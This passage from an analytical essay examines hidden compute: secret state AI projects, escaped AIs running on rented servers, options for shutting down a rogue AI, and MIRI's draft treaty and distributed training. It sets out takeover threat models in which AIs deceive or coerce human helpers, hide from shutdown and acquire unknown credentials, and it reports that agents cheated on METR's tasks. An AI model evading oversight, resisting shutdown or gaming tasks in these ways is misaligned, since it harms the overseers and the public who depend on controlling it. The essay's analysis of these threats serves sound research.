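Sceptics of the secrecy argument reply that a state could install its chips in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity, such as a steelworks. This is plausible for a modest cluster, since a site with 100,000 H100s needs 145 to 180 megawatts, which is within the range of a large electric steelworks. Power could also come from outside the public grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might be able to generate a substantial amount covertly. The idea is much less plausible for the zone in *AI 2027*, because very few factories draw 4 gigawatts. Using a factory also wouldn't hide the purchase of the chips, and a steelworks that stopped shipping steel but used as much electricity as before would look odd.

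The sceptics also doubt that the project has to be so large. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, working with far less compute than its American rivals, released a model that competed with one OpenAI had released the month before. The sceptics conclude that a few thousand chips and a few hundred very good researchers might be enough. A cluster of that size would be hard to find. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, a site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts and can't be distinguished by its electricity use from a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse.

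But such a cluster is far from the frontier. With 5,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, a 90-day run would use about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, around a thirtieth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. DeepSeek also benefited from competitors publishing many of their methods and selling access to their models. A small secret project could follow closely behind such competitors, but it would need some other advantage to overtake them.

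In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark has Prometheus improve itself on a single cluster in an afternoon. Self-improvement is also fast in *AI 2027*, but it takes far more hardware. By September 2027, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of an AI that is better at AI research than any human and thinks about fifty times as fast. They speed up algorithmic progress only about fiftyfold because they have to wait for their experiments to run. If research needs that much computing, a hidden cluster of a few thousand chips will fall behind, and Katzke and Futerman are right that a serious project is too big to hide. Their argument fails if Tegmark's picture is closer to the truth, since one room of hardware may then be enough. Nobody knows how far an AI could improve itself on fixed hardware, but Tegmark's assumption that it would take only an afternoon is extreme.

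### The claim about Beijing Military City

*Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, by Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, applies the idea of a covert project to a real military complex in south-west Beijing. Citing the *Financial Times*, Webster reports that the complex covers about 1,500 acres (600 hectares), ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. He reasons that an official military purpose would explain the heavy security, that the site has room to expand, and that a nearby lake could cool the computers and partly mask their heat. He also argues that AI training works best on a single large campus.

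Webster presents this as a possibility and says there is "no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities" there. He describes his search for it as preliminary and non-specialist. He adds that a Chinese government running a covert programme would try to conceal the evidence, but the same would be true at any military base in China, so this gives no reason to suspect this one. ChatGPT generated the essay's picture of excavators at work in the complex.

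Webster's evidence fits other explanations at least as well. Scher and Thiergart warn that methods for detecting underground construction may not be able to tell a datacenter from other underground structures, and Webster himself thinks the complex is probably a hardened command centre. His comparison with Meta's planned campus in Louisiana is also misleading. He puts the campus at about 92 acres, which matches the buildings' planned floor area of four million square feet, but the site covers more than 2,000 acres.

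The lake would help less than he suggests. A gigawatt of heat spread over one square kilometre of water is 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as the midday summer sun, but it would continue all night and make the lake noticeably warm. A much smaller datacenter could escape notice more easily, but it would not need 1,500 acres. The claim would be much stronger if someone found a power station or high-voltage lines supplying the complex with far more electricity than a command centre could use.

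## Hidden computing run by an AI itself

A secret state project needs a large site mainly because it has to train a new model. An AI that has escaped its developer is already trained, so at first it only needs machines to run on, which could be ordinary servers in someone else's datacenter.

### Running a model and training one

To run a trained model, a computer loads the model's parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) into its chips' memory. It then does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, because the computer also has to work out how to correct each parameter. Training covers trillions of tokens, and the developer wants the result within months, so thousands of chips have to work at once.

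Meta published the details of its model Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens using up to 16,384 H100s:

training: 6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

running: 2 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ ≈ 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token

The model's parameters take up 405 gigabytes when stored as 8-bit numbers, so the whole model fits on one server with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes of memory. Chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, but even at 10% of their peak speed these eight would produce about 2,000 tokens a second. That is enough to run 100 copies of the model at 20 tokens a second each. The server draws about 10 kilowatts. Training the model on the same server would take nearly 380 years at 40% utilisation.

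The strongest models of 2026 are probably larger, and they write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a server would run fewer copies of them. Training a model still takes far more computing power than running it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026) that the sites able to run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have produced it. Barnett argues in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) that once someone has trained a dangerous model, limits on training matter less and governments have to control who runs it.

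The visibility of large sites therefore offers little protection against an AI that is only trying to keep running. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, which uses about as much electricity as a large hospital, could run roughly 125,000 copies of a model the size of Llama. But the same cluster would take four years to match the training run for Grok 4. To train a much more capable successor, an escaped AI would need a large site or a long time.

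### Karnofsky's headquarters

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used the difference between training and running in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He argues that AIs no cleverer than people could overpower humanity by outnumbering it, and he leaves aside why they would want to. He assumes a human-level AI that takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The computing that went into training it could then pay for

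10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

of the AI's work, or several hundred million copies for about a year each.

These copies start out on the machines of the company that made them and spread through the economy as other firms adopt them. The firms own the hardware and pay for its power and repairs because the AIs make money for them. Most of the servers are in a few areas that people could shut down or attack, so the AIs need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", with property and servers that are safe from shutdown. In one version, human allies rent the servers and buy the property in their own names, with money the AIs helped them earn. The AIs recruit these people by deceiving them, threatening them or promising to treat them well later. The owner's technicians would presumably maintain the rented servers as they do any other customer's. In another version, the AIs stay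 on the servers of a company that keeps paying the bills because it believes they are working for it.

A huge population of AIs would probably need more than the "relatively modest amount of property" that Karnofsky thinks could house it, judging by his own figures. An H100 at 40% utilisation could run four of his AIs, so a million copies would need 250,000 H100s, two and a half times as many as in the 100,000-chip example. A site with 10,000 H100s would hold 40,000 copies, and its chips would cost much more than its power. At Epoch AI's rates, the site would cost nearly $500 million to build, while electricity for its computing hardware would cost about $9 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

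The secrecy is also temporary. Karnofsky expects the headquarters to buy more computing, build factories and acquire weapons until humans hesitate to attack it, as they would many small countries today. A government that found it late would face the same choice as in Yudkowsky's airstrike scenario, except that the AI would own the datacenter. Karnofsky calls these details necessarily speculative and offers them as examples.

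### Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Yudkowsky and Soares demand a worldwide ban, includes a story about Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. The YouTube channel AI in Context adapted the story into a video and published a list of the changes it made, which quotes the book's passages on hardware. Early in the story, Sable works on mathematics problems for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, with Galvanic supplying the machines and paying for everything. If the GPUs were H100s, the computing hardware would draw about 255 megawatts, so the story begins at a large and conspicuous site.

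Sable performs better the more machines it runs on, because it thinks as one mind across all of them, so being confined to a small hidden cluster would be a serious handicap. In the book, each GPU produces a hundred vectors (the lists of numbers in which Sable reasons) a second. At that rate, 2,000 GPUs would need 67 days for what the full cluster does in sixteen hours, and the thinking would probably be worse. AI in Context dropped the assumption of a single mind to stay closer to existing models. In its retelling, Sable runs as many separate copies, and each could be as clever on one rented server as in Galvanic's datacenter, which would make the AI harder to find.

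Later in the book, Galvanic makes a smaller model, Sable-mini, by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. Sable secretly makes sure the result is what it wants. Companies distil models because small ones are cheaper to run and sell, so Galvanic and its customers would presumably pay for the computers that run Sable-mini. Sable also builds narrow, obedient versions of itself, including one for biomedicine. The story then moves on to a global pandemic.

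An AI would need people to do its laboratory work. On the book's website, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* suggests that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory, whom it could pay, blackmail, trick or just ask. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the users who protested when OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, and to the hundreds of people who turned up for a Halloween parade that an AI had invented. These cases show that people can become attached to an AI or believe what it tells them, but secretly working in a laboratory for an AI is a much bigger step than complaining to a company or going to a parade.

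Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk, objects to the story's pace. In the discussion around *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she complains that Sable overnight gains a completely new ability and desire to escape, then takes over the world within months. Yudkowsky and Soares address a similar question in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*. They describe the story as especially slow and comprehensible among the plausible scenarios, since they could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible and gone straight to superintelligence. This explains their choice of plot but doesn't answer Collier's objection, because she doubts that Sable's ability would jump so suddenly.

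### From a threat model to incidents

In November 2024, the AI-testing organisation METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, a paper by Clymer, Wijk and Barnes on AIs that copy themselves across the world's computers and operate outside human control. That danger was still hypothetical, and METR has since examined a more immediate one, the "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run inside an AI company without its permission. The hidden computing then happens on the company's own machines, in a publicly known datacenter.

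Such an AI may seek extra computing to solve the problems it is given, even if it doesn't want freedom. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains that companies train their models to be very aggressive about solving problems, and that extra computing helps with most problems. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, and METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary, METR judged that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against a company trying to shut them down.

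The companies have released stronger models since then. In September 2026, the Associated Press article *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* reported that researchers found a breakaway AI increasingly plausible. Colgan and colleagues note that agents have already obtained and used accounts and credentials that their operators did not know about. These are much less than a headquarters, but they make shutdown harder because a company can't revoke access it doesn't know exists.

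### Money, repairs and people

An AI that runs on rented machines needs income. Karnofsky expects AIs with the skills of scientists, engineers and financial traders to earn a great deal, but an escaped copy would have to compete with legal copies of the same model. If the developer sells the model's work for slightly more than the computing costs, nobody will pay a stranger much more for it, and the escaped copy will have little left over to rent more chips. It might earn more through crime, but that would give the police a reason to look for the machines.

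This objection is weaker if governments have kept human-level AI rare. Karnofsky describes that case with an image from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The world would be full of computers that nobody was using for such an AI, and a single escaped copy would have little competition for work or server space. A strict limit on AI would reduce the number of systems that might escape, but it would make an escape more dangerous.

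Sceptics also point out how much human labour keeps computers running. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, METR's Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could maintain itself and keep growing if every human died. It would need to operate power stations, mines and chip factories, and build the robots that work in them. Cotra guesses that AI currently depends on tens of millions of people. She thinks it will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficiency within twenty years at less than 10%, and his median estimate is fifty years.

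Lee expects progress in the physical world to be slow. The sidewalk delivery robots he saw working well six years ago still aren't everywhere. A robot that breaks down every week isn't worth much, and nobody has built one as durable as a human body. He also suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, everyone else might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of what the workers know isn't in textbooks. Cotra replies that AI companies badly need more chips, so they have good reason to train AIs on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently general AI could work out the rest by trial and error. *The Industrial Explosion* tentatively estimates that self-replicating robots could double in number in about a year, given plenty of AI labour and today's physical technology. But that growth can start only once robots can do all the work of making robots, which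 is the step Lee doubts.

Lee's argument is strong against scenarios in which an AI kills everyone soon after escaping, since its machines would then fail for lack of parts, but it is weak against hidden computing. People already make chips and repair power lines for paying customers, and they would continue without knowing that one customer was an AI. Only a few helpers would have to know. Cotra worries mainly about the period before AIs are fully self-sufficient, when thousands of people might be enough to sustain them and a small group could be coerced or persuaded to help.

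In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Jake Steckler (2026) doubts that hidden AIs could turn computing into military power. He takes the recent incidents seriously but does not see them as the first steps towards an AI overthrowing governments by force. He would rather policymakers worked on poorly controlled AI in military systems, partly because many of the remedies would also reduce the more extreme risks. In Cotra's own scenario, which he quotes, rogue agents gradually take over the running of an AI company without needing a secret base, and governments and their armed forces come to depend on the company's systems.

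### Shutting it down

Colgan and colleagues find that American officials could not quickly cut the power to a rogue AI within the law. They consider a moderately dangerous AI, because the legal obstacles might disappear in a national emergency, and assume that investigators can identify its hardware. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would probably have to go to court. Disconnecting the site from the grid might not stop the AI either, since datacenters kept running on backup power when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. Cutting the power would probably also fail if the AI could restart elsewhere before officials had noticed it and issued an order.

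In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers a much worse situation, in which an AI is spreading around the world and threatens a catastrophe so severe that governments would accept enormous damage to stop it. He assesses three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone.

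The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse burns out electronics on the ground. One detonation produces a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Even then, nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A metal-sided building without windows cuts the field inside to a tenth, and large computing facilities may be similarly shielded. The pulses would probably do more harm to power grids, which people would need to fight back. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the operation for a first strike and retaliate.

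The aim of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. The United States could try to force the large network companies to withdraw the routes that carry traffic between networks, but many of these companies are abroad. It might more easily disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. Most attempts to look up an address would fail after about a day, but Vermeer thinks this would hinder people more than it would hinder a capable AI.

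Physically disconnecting the network would be more thorough, but there are more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and some key cables would disrupt most traffic but not stop all of it. Any of these shutdowns would also interrupt banking, public safety and industrial control systems. The AI would still be running on the machines it already had, and people would have to track it down without the internet.

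The remaining option is to use other AI against the rogue AI. One kind of program would copy itself widely to use up the computing the rogue AI needs, and another would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other measures, though they are highly speculative. Programs restricted enough to stay under human control might lose to an unrestricted opponent. But they would have an advantage in hardware, since governments could give them whole datacenters while the rogue AI would have to use whatever machines it could get.

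A government's response to a rogue AI depends on knowing what it is fighting. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise from October 2025, participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need because it would shape how other countries responded.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three measures is likely to be reliable, so prevention matters most. He also urges governments to plan together before a crisis. With such a plan, many countries could act at once on their own territory, using local measures such as cutting power to individual datacenters. He did not assess these local measures because one country could not apply them worldwide.

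## The MIRI draft treaty and training spread over many sites

Governments that want to prevent an AI catastrophe by agreement must decide in advance which computing to forbid and how to check on one another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty with numerical limits and a commentary on each article. Its authors work on the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the team published the text in November 2025 as an example of what states could sign. The text develops an earlier draft from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The earlier draft relied on a strong international authority, whereas this one leaves most of the checking to the United States and China.

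In this section, a rogue datacenter is a site that breaks the treaty, either an unregistered cluster that should have been registered or a registered one used for forbidden training. Much of the treaty's enforcement relies on dangerous training needing many chips in one place, but engineers have spent years reducing that need.

### The coalition and its limits on training

The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first two members of its Executive Council. The council would act only when both agreed, and either could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would keep the registers and coordinate monitoring. Other countries could join the agreement but would have no vote unless the two founders admitted them to the council.

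The agreement bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must report the code, data and expected total compute. The run can begin only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing. It may use only techniques on an approved list, so that inspectors would notice a newly invented method. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. People may keep using models from before the agreement, many of which are free to download, but may not train any of them further by more than 10²³ FLOP.

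The ban would apply to training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Existing laws set higher thresholds, 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53, and only impose extra duties on developers who pass them. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the ban's threshold, and renting the chips for a run of that size cost about a million dollars.

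Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They also expect the same number of FLOP to produce better models by the time an agreement takes effect, citing an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The agreement therefore restricts research into more efficient training, as Yudkowsky and Soares also propose, and into better AI chips.

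### Sixteen chips and five years

Inspectors cannot see from outside a building how many operations its chips have performed, so the agreement limits hardware as well. Within 120 days, each country must put every cluster of more than 16 H100e into facilities that it has declared to the Technical Body. It must also register the chips and let inspectors monitor their use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is twice the eight GPUs in Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

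A cluster of 16 H100s is too slow to finish a forbidden run in any convenient time. The agreement rates an H100 at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 16 of them would need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 5 years

Scher and colleagues estimate a shorter time, two years, because they assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Two years is a less comfortable margin against a violator whose rivals have all stopped. On the same assumptions, the cluster would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, so the agreement cannot stop people from secretly doing small runs in the monitored range.

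The low limits also mean inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites than those in earlier scenarios. About 325 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, and their computing hardware would use as much electricity as 350 American households. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate sites with 10,000 H100e, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. As with the book's eight-GPU limit, enforcement would depend mostly on chip registries and sales records.

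### Inspections and the use of force

A country that suspects a hidden cluster elsewhere can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, an idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the council approves, the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year.

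However, the council must approve inspections unanimously, so the United States could block one in Texas and China could block one in Inner Mongolia. The chemical weapons treaty is stricter, since its inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop them. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely on their own intelligence services as well, and a veto would presumably make the other side more suspicious. But the agreement gives neither country a right to enter a suspected site in the other's territory.

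The measures against violators begin with diplomacy, trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. These can target a country that never signed. The attacker must explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory. The other members promise not to retaliate. As in Yudkowsky's 2023 article, the purpose of stating this in advance is deterrence.

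Under the agreement, a member with credible evidence can attack, even by air strike, without the consent of the council or either power, and the council reviews the action afterwards. An inspection requires both powers' consent. Members must also assume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. The rule that force must be necessary and proportionate would protect most offenders, but that protection depends heavily on how a frightened government interprets the rule.

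That presumption would cover more than the largest companies. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, describes a run that began in August 2026 at Marin, an open research project that started at Stanford University. The model has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for each token, and the plan is to train it on 18 trillion tokens:

6 × 2.3 × 10¹⁰ × 1.8 × 10¹³ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

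The Chinese business site Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the total compute for Stanford's Marin training run at about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on 11 of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks over about three months. The project is not secret, since Marin publishes its code, data and results during training. The government of a member state would tell the project to stop, but in a country outside the agreement the same project would count as an attempt to build superintelligence.

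### Training with occasional averaging

Ordinary training is impractical over the internet because the machines must exchange data at every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years.

Researchers have published ways to exchange much less data. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind whose title stands for "distributed low-communication", give each group of chips its own copy of the model. Each group trains its copy for many steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others. The groups then average the changes they have made and apply the result to a shared model, from which they all start the next round. With M groups, the average is

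average change = (change₁ + change₂ + … + change_M) ÷ M

where each change is the difference between a group's copy after its local steps and the shared model it started from. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) adds that the shared update usually includes momentum, which means that it carries over part of the direction of earlier rounds.

Groups that average their copies of the model once every 500 steps communicate one five-hundredth as much as groups that communicate at every step. In Douillard and colleagues' experiment, eight groups produced a model as good as one trained with an exchange at every step. Later results were a little less favourable. The copies drift apart between averages, which wastes some of the work, and Epoch AI reports that going from one group to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor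 of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in the number of groups had the same effect, training across 10,000 groups would take about six times as many FLOP as training in one cluster.

Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to want this technique. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, presents a newer version as a way to train across distant datacenters and cope better with hardware failures. The accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), reports that the system produced results comparable to standard training and kept working through continuous hardware failures the researchers deliberately caused.

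Other groups have trained models over the public internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes the largest such run up to then. Volunteers and paid contributors, who could join or leave at any time, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The run used roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the agreement's limit. The model's test scores were close to those of Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a datacenter on nearly twice as many tokens, though the two used different data and methods.

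In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a later run by his company, with 100 billion parameters. He calls it the largest over the open internet and says it reached about 65% of the speed of an equivalent datacenter. But it is an early run, and a model with more parameters does not necessarily use more FLOP in training, so Covenant-72B may still hold the record for computation. In *Agora* (2026), the company Pluralis Research reports that 330 contributors with much weaker hardware, mostly consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days, at 63% of the efficiency of a central cluster of H100s.

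### Twenty-three sites and ten gigawatts

Spreading a training run over several sites can also help a company that cannot get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical run on 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare. Together the sites would draw 10 GW and could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as large as Grok 4's, in about 100 days.

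Unlike in DiLoCo, the sites in Epoch AI's plan would exchange corrections at every step, so they would need links far faster than the internet. The plan has 4,800 km of dedicated optical fibre, a distance signals would travel in only 24 milliseconds. Each exchange would take less than a quarter of a second, compared with about five seconds of computing, so the run would last at most five days longer than on a single site. The network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of constructing the datacenters. Epoch AI still expects companies to build single campuses where they can, because long links add points of failure and each location needs its own permits and skilled workers.

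The table compares this run with smaller ones and with the agreement's limit.

| Training run | FLOP | Multiple of the 10²⁴ limit | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agora* | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.03 | 330 contributors on the internet |
| Covenant-72B | 5 × 10²³ | 0.5 | Contributors on the internet |
| Marin 535B (planned) | 2.5 to 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 to 2.7 | 11 racks |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 | One site in Memphis |
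| Epoch AI's example (hypothetical) | 5 × 10²⁸ | 50,000 | 23 sites joined by fibre |

Treaty inspectors would have little trouble identifying the 23 sites. The average site would draw more than 400 MW, over twice as much as the 100,000-chip example, and all of them would be far above the 16-chip limit. Stopping them by force would be harder, because a government that had planned to bomb one building would instead have to attack many sites in different states, or cut the links between them and hope that nobody repaired them before negotiations ended.

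### The memory threshold

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concludes that training spread over many small sites weakens any threshold based on the size of a single cluster. The draft treaty already forbids such training above its limits, since it counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster wherever they are, but this rule is hard to enforce.

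MIRI's remedy is a second threshold, for accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. A set of chips now counts as a covered cluster if it exceeds either 16 H100e of computing capacity or 1,280 gigabytes (GB) of this memory, the total for 16 H100s with 80 GB each. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered chips and require five times as many sites.

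The number of sites probably matters more than the cost. A government determined to build superintelligence could pay double, but each additional site needs premises, electricity and technicians, any of whom could become a whistleblower. MIRI thinks such a project is highly unlikely to stay secret, given these risks, the initial search for existing chips and the threat of inspections.

This argument is reasonable, but MIRI overstates it in two places. It says the new threshold "closes the distributed training loophole", but it estimates only that violations would become more expensive and easier to detect. It also relies on random inspections by the United States and China, but the agreement allows a challenge inspection only if there is credible information and both countries consent.

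### Results beyond the demonstrated runs

MIRI's estimates come from a simulator that extends the results of published experiments to much larger runs than anyone has tried. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the computation used for Grok 4. Epoch AI's sixfold penalty for 10,000 groups is also extrapolated, from measurements on eight groups. If averaging works worse than expected with very many participants, nobody could carry out the kind of training MIRI is worried about. If engineers find better methods, the memory threshold will hinder a violator less than MIRI thinks.

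The computing power used in the largest internet-based training runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI still doubts that these runs will catch up this decade, because their organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. That is less reassuring under the agreement, which would hold legal training at 10²⁴ FLOP while the technique kept improving. Covenant-72B used a thousandth of the computing power of a frontier run, but half of what the agreement would allow. At its peak, the volunteer protein-simulation project Folding@home had enough computing power to do 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, twenty times the limit. However, these projects recruit strangers in public, and a forbidden project could not do that without inspectors noticing.

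*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to regulate AI through its chips, warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling up. It identifies Mueller as the strongest sceptic. He argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. He thinks this is unrealistic at best.

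Mueller's objection goes too far when applied to an agreement that exempts small clusters and home computers. It would be much stronger if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would then eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. This is their main reason for restricting research, including research on distributed training methods that would let people develop superintelligence outside monitored sites. But DiLoCo and its successors are already public, so engineers would still know these methods even if a ban slowed further improvements.

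### The burden on small owners

Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100e partly to spare hobbyists, very few of whom own half a million dollars' worth of chips. The limit is more likely to affect universities and small companies. A single Nvidia 72-GPU rack counts as a covered cluster, as do three eight-GPU H100 servers in the same building. Owners of covered clusters might have to move them to a larger, monitored datacenter and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this would be very burdensome, because many customers already rent computing that way. It would be harder for a hospital that keeps patient records on its own machines, or for a company that does not want foreign inspectors near its designs.

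The memory threshold could also affect people who have nothing to do with AI. Nvidia's RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, has 24 GB of memory and about a seventh of an H100's speed. Fifty-four of them in one building would exceed the 1,280 GB threshold, although together they compute only about as fast as eight H100s. An animation studio or a university computer room could easily own that many. The agreement leaves the definition of an AI chip to an annex, which might exempt gaming cards. But *Agora* shows that people can train models on consumer cards, so a broad exemption would partly defeat MIRI's purpose in adding the threshold.

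Researchers would also need permission for fairly modest experiments. Before its large run, Marin released a series of test models trained with up to 10²³ FLOP, ten times the threshold for monitoring. Under the agreement, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the largest of these in writing, and either country could refuse. The Technical Body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology, but either of the council's two members could veto those too.

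### Whether Washington and Beijing would sign

Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt AI development. Under the agreement, the United States would give up its technological lead, and each country would let the other's inspectors into its most valuable datacenters. Each might also suspect that the other had proposed the agreement to slow its rival down. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to reconsider if their leaders come to believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, since even a 10% chance of that is far more risk than governments accept from any other technology. That is plausible, but the agreement then depends on leaders changing their minds, and its text can do little to persuade them.

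Taiwan is a further obstacle because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, but Beijing would not accept Taiwan as a party to the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections, under which Taiwan admits international inspectors without being a party to the non-proliferation treaty.

Past arms control offers some encouragement. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made rival powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the Soviet Union and the United States later let each other's inspectors monitor missile factories. But Japan gave two years' notice before leaving the naval treaty in 1936 and then needed years to build its new battleships. A country that left the AI agreement would already have working datacenters. With 100,000 H100s, it would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. One critic who took part in several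 war games of such a regime reported that it often broke down.

Scher and colleagues considered having governments destroy the chips and close the factories, which might leave a country that broke away needing a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this so that people could keep the benefits of existing AI, and they rely on monitoring and the threat of force instead. The agreement would also let the council cap chip production and require devices that could switch chips off remotely, but nobody has yet shown that such devices would withstand a determined government.

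Because the political will is missing, Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages. However, delay could make the agreement harder to verify. The agreement mainly limits training, because they judged that the models of August 2025 could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence themselves. Developers have since released much stronger models. If an existing model can do useful AI research, inspectors would also have to check what people are asking it to do, and Scher and colleagues are unsure how difficult that would be.

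## The covert project in AI 2040: Plan A

The MIRI team wrote their treaty to stop dangerous training altogether. In July 2026 another group proposed a deal under which the United States and China would keep developing AI, but more slowly, and each would assume that the other was cheating. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

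*AI 2040: Plan A* is a proposal written as a story by Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*. Their announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal, but the two governments make one and delay it until 2040. China signs the deal but secretly keeps some of its chips, so the rogue datacenter in this scenario is a covert project that also breaks a treaty.

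### Chips in inspected sites

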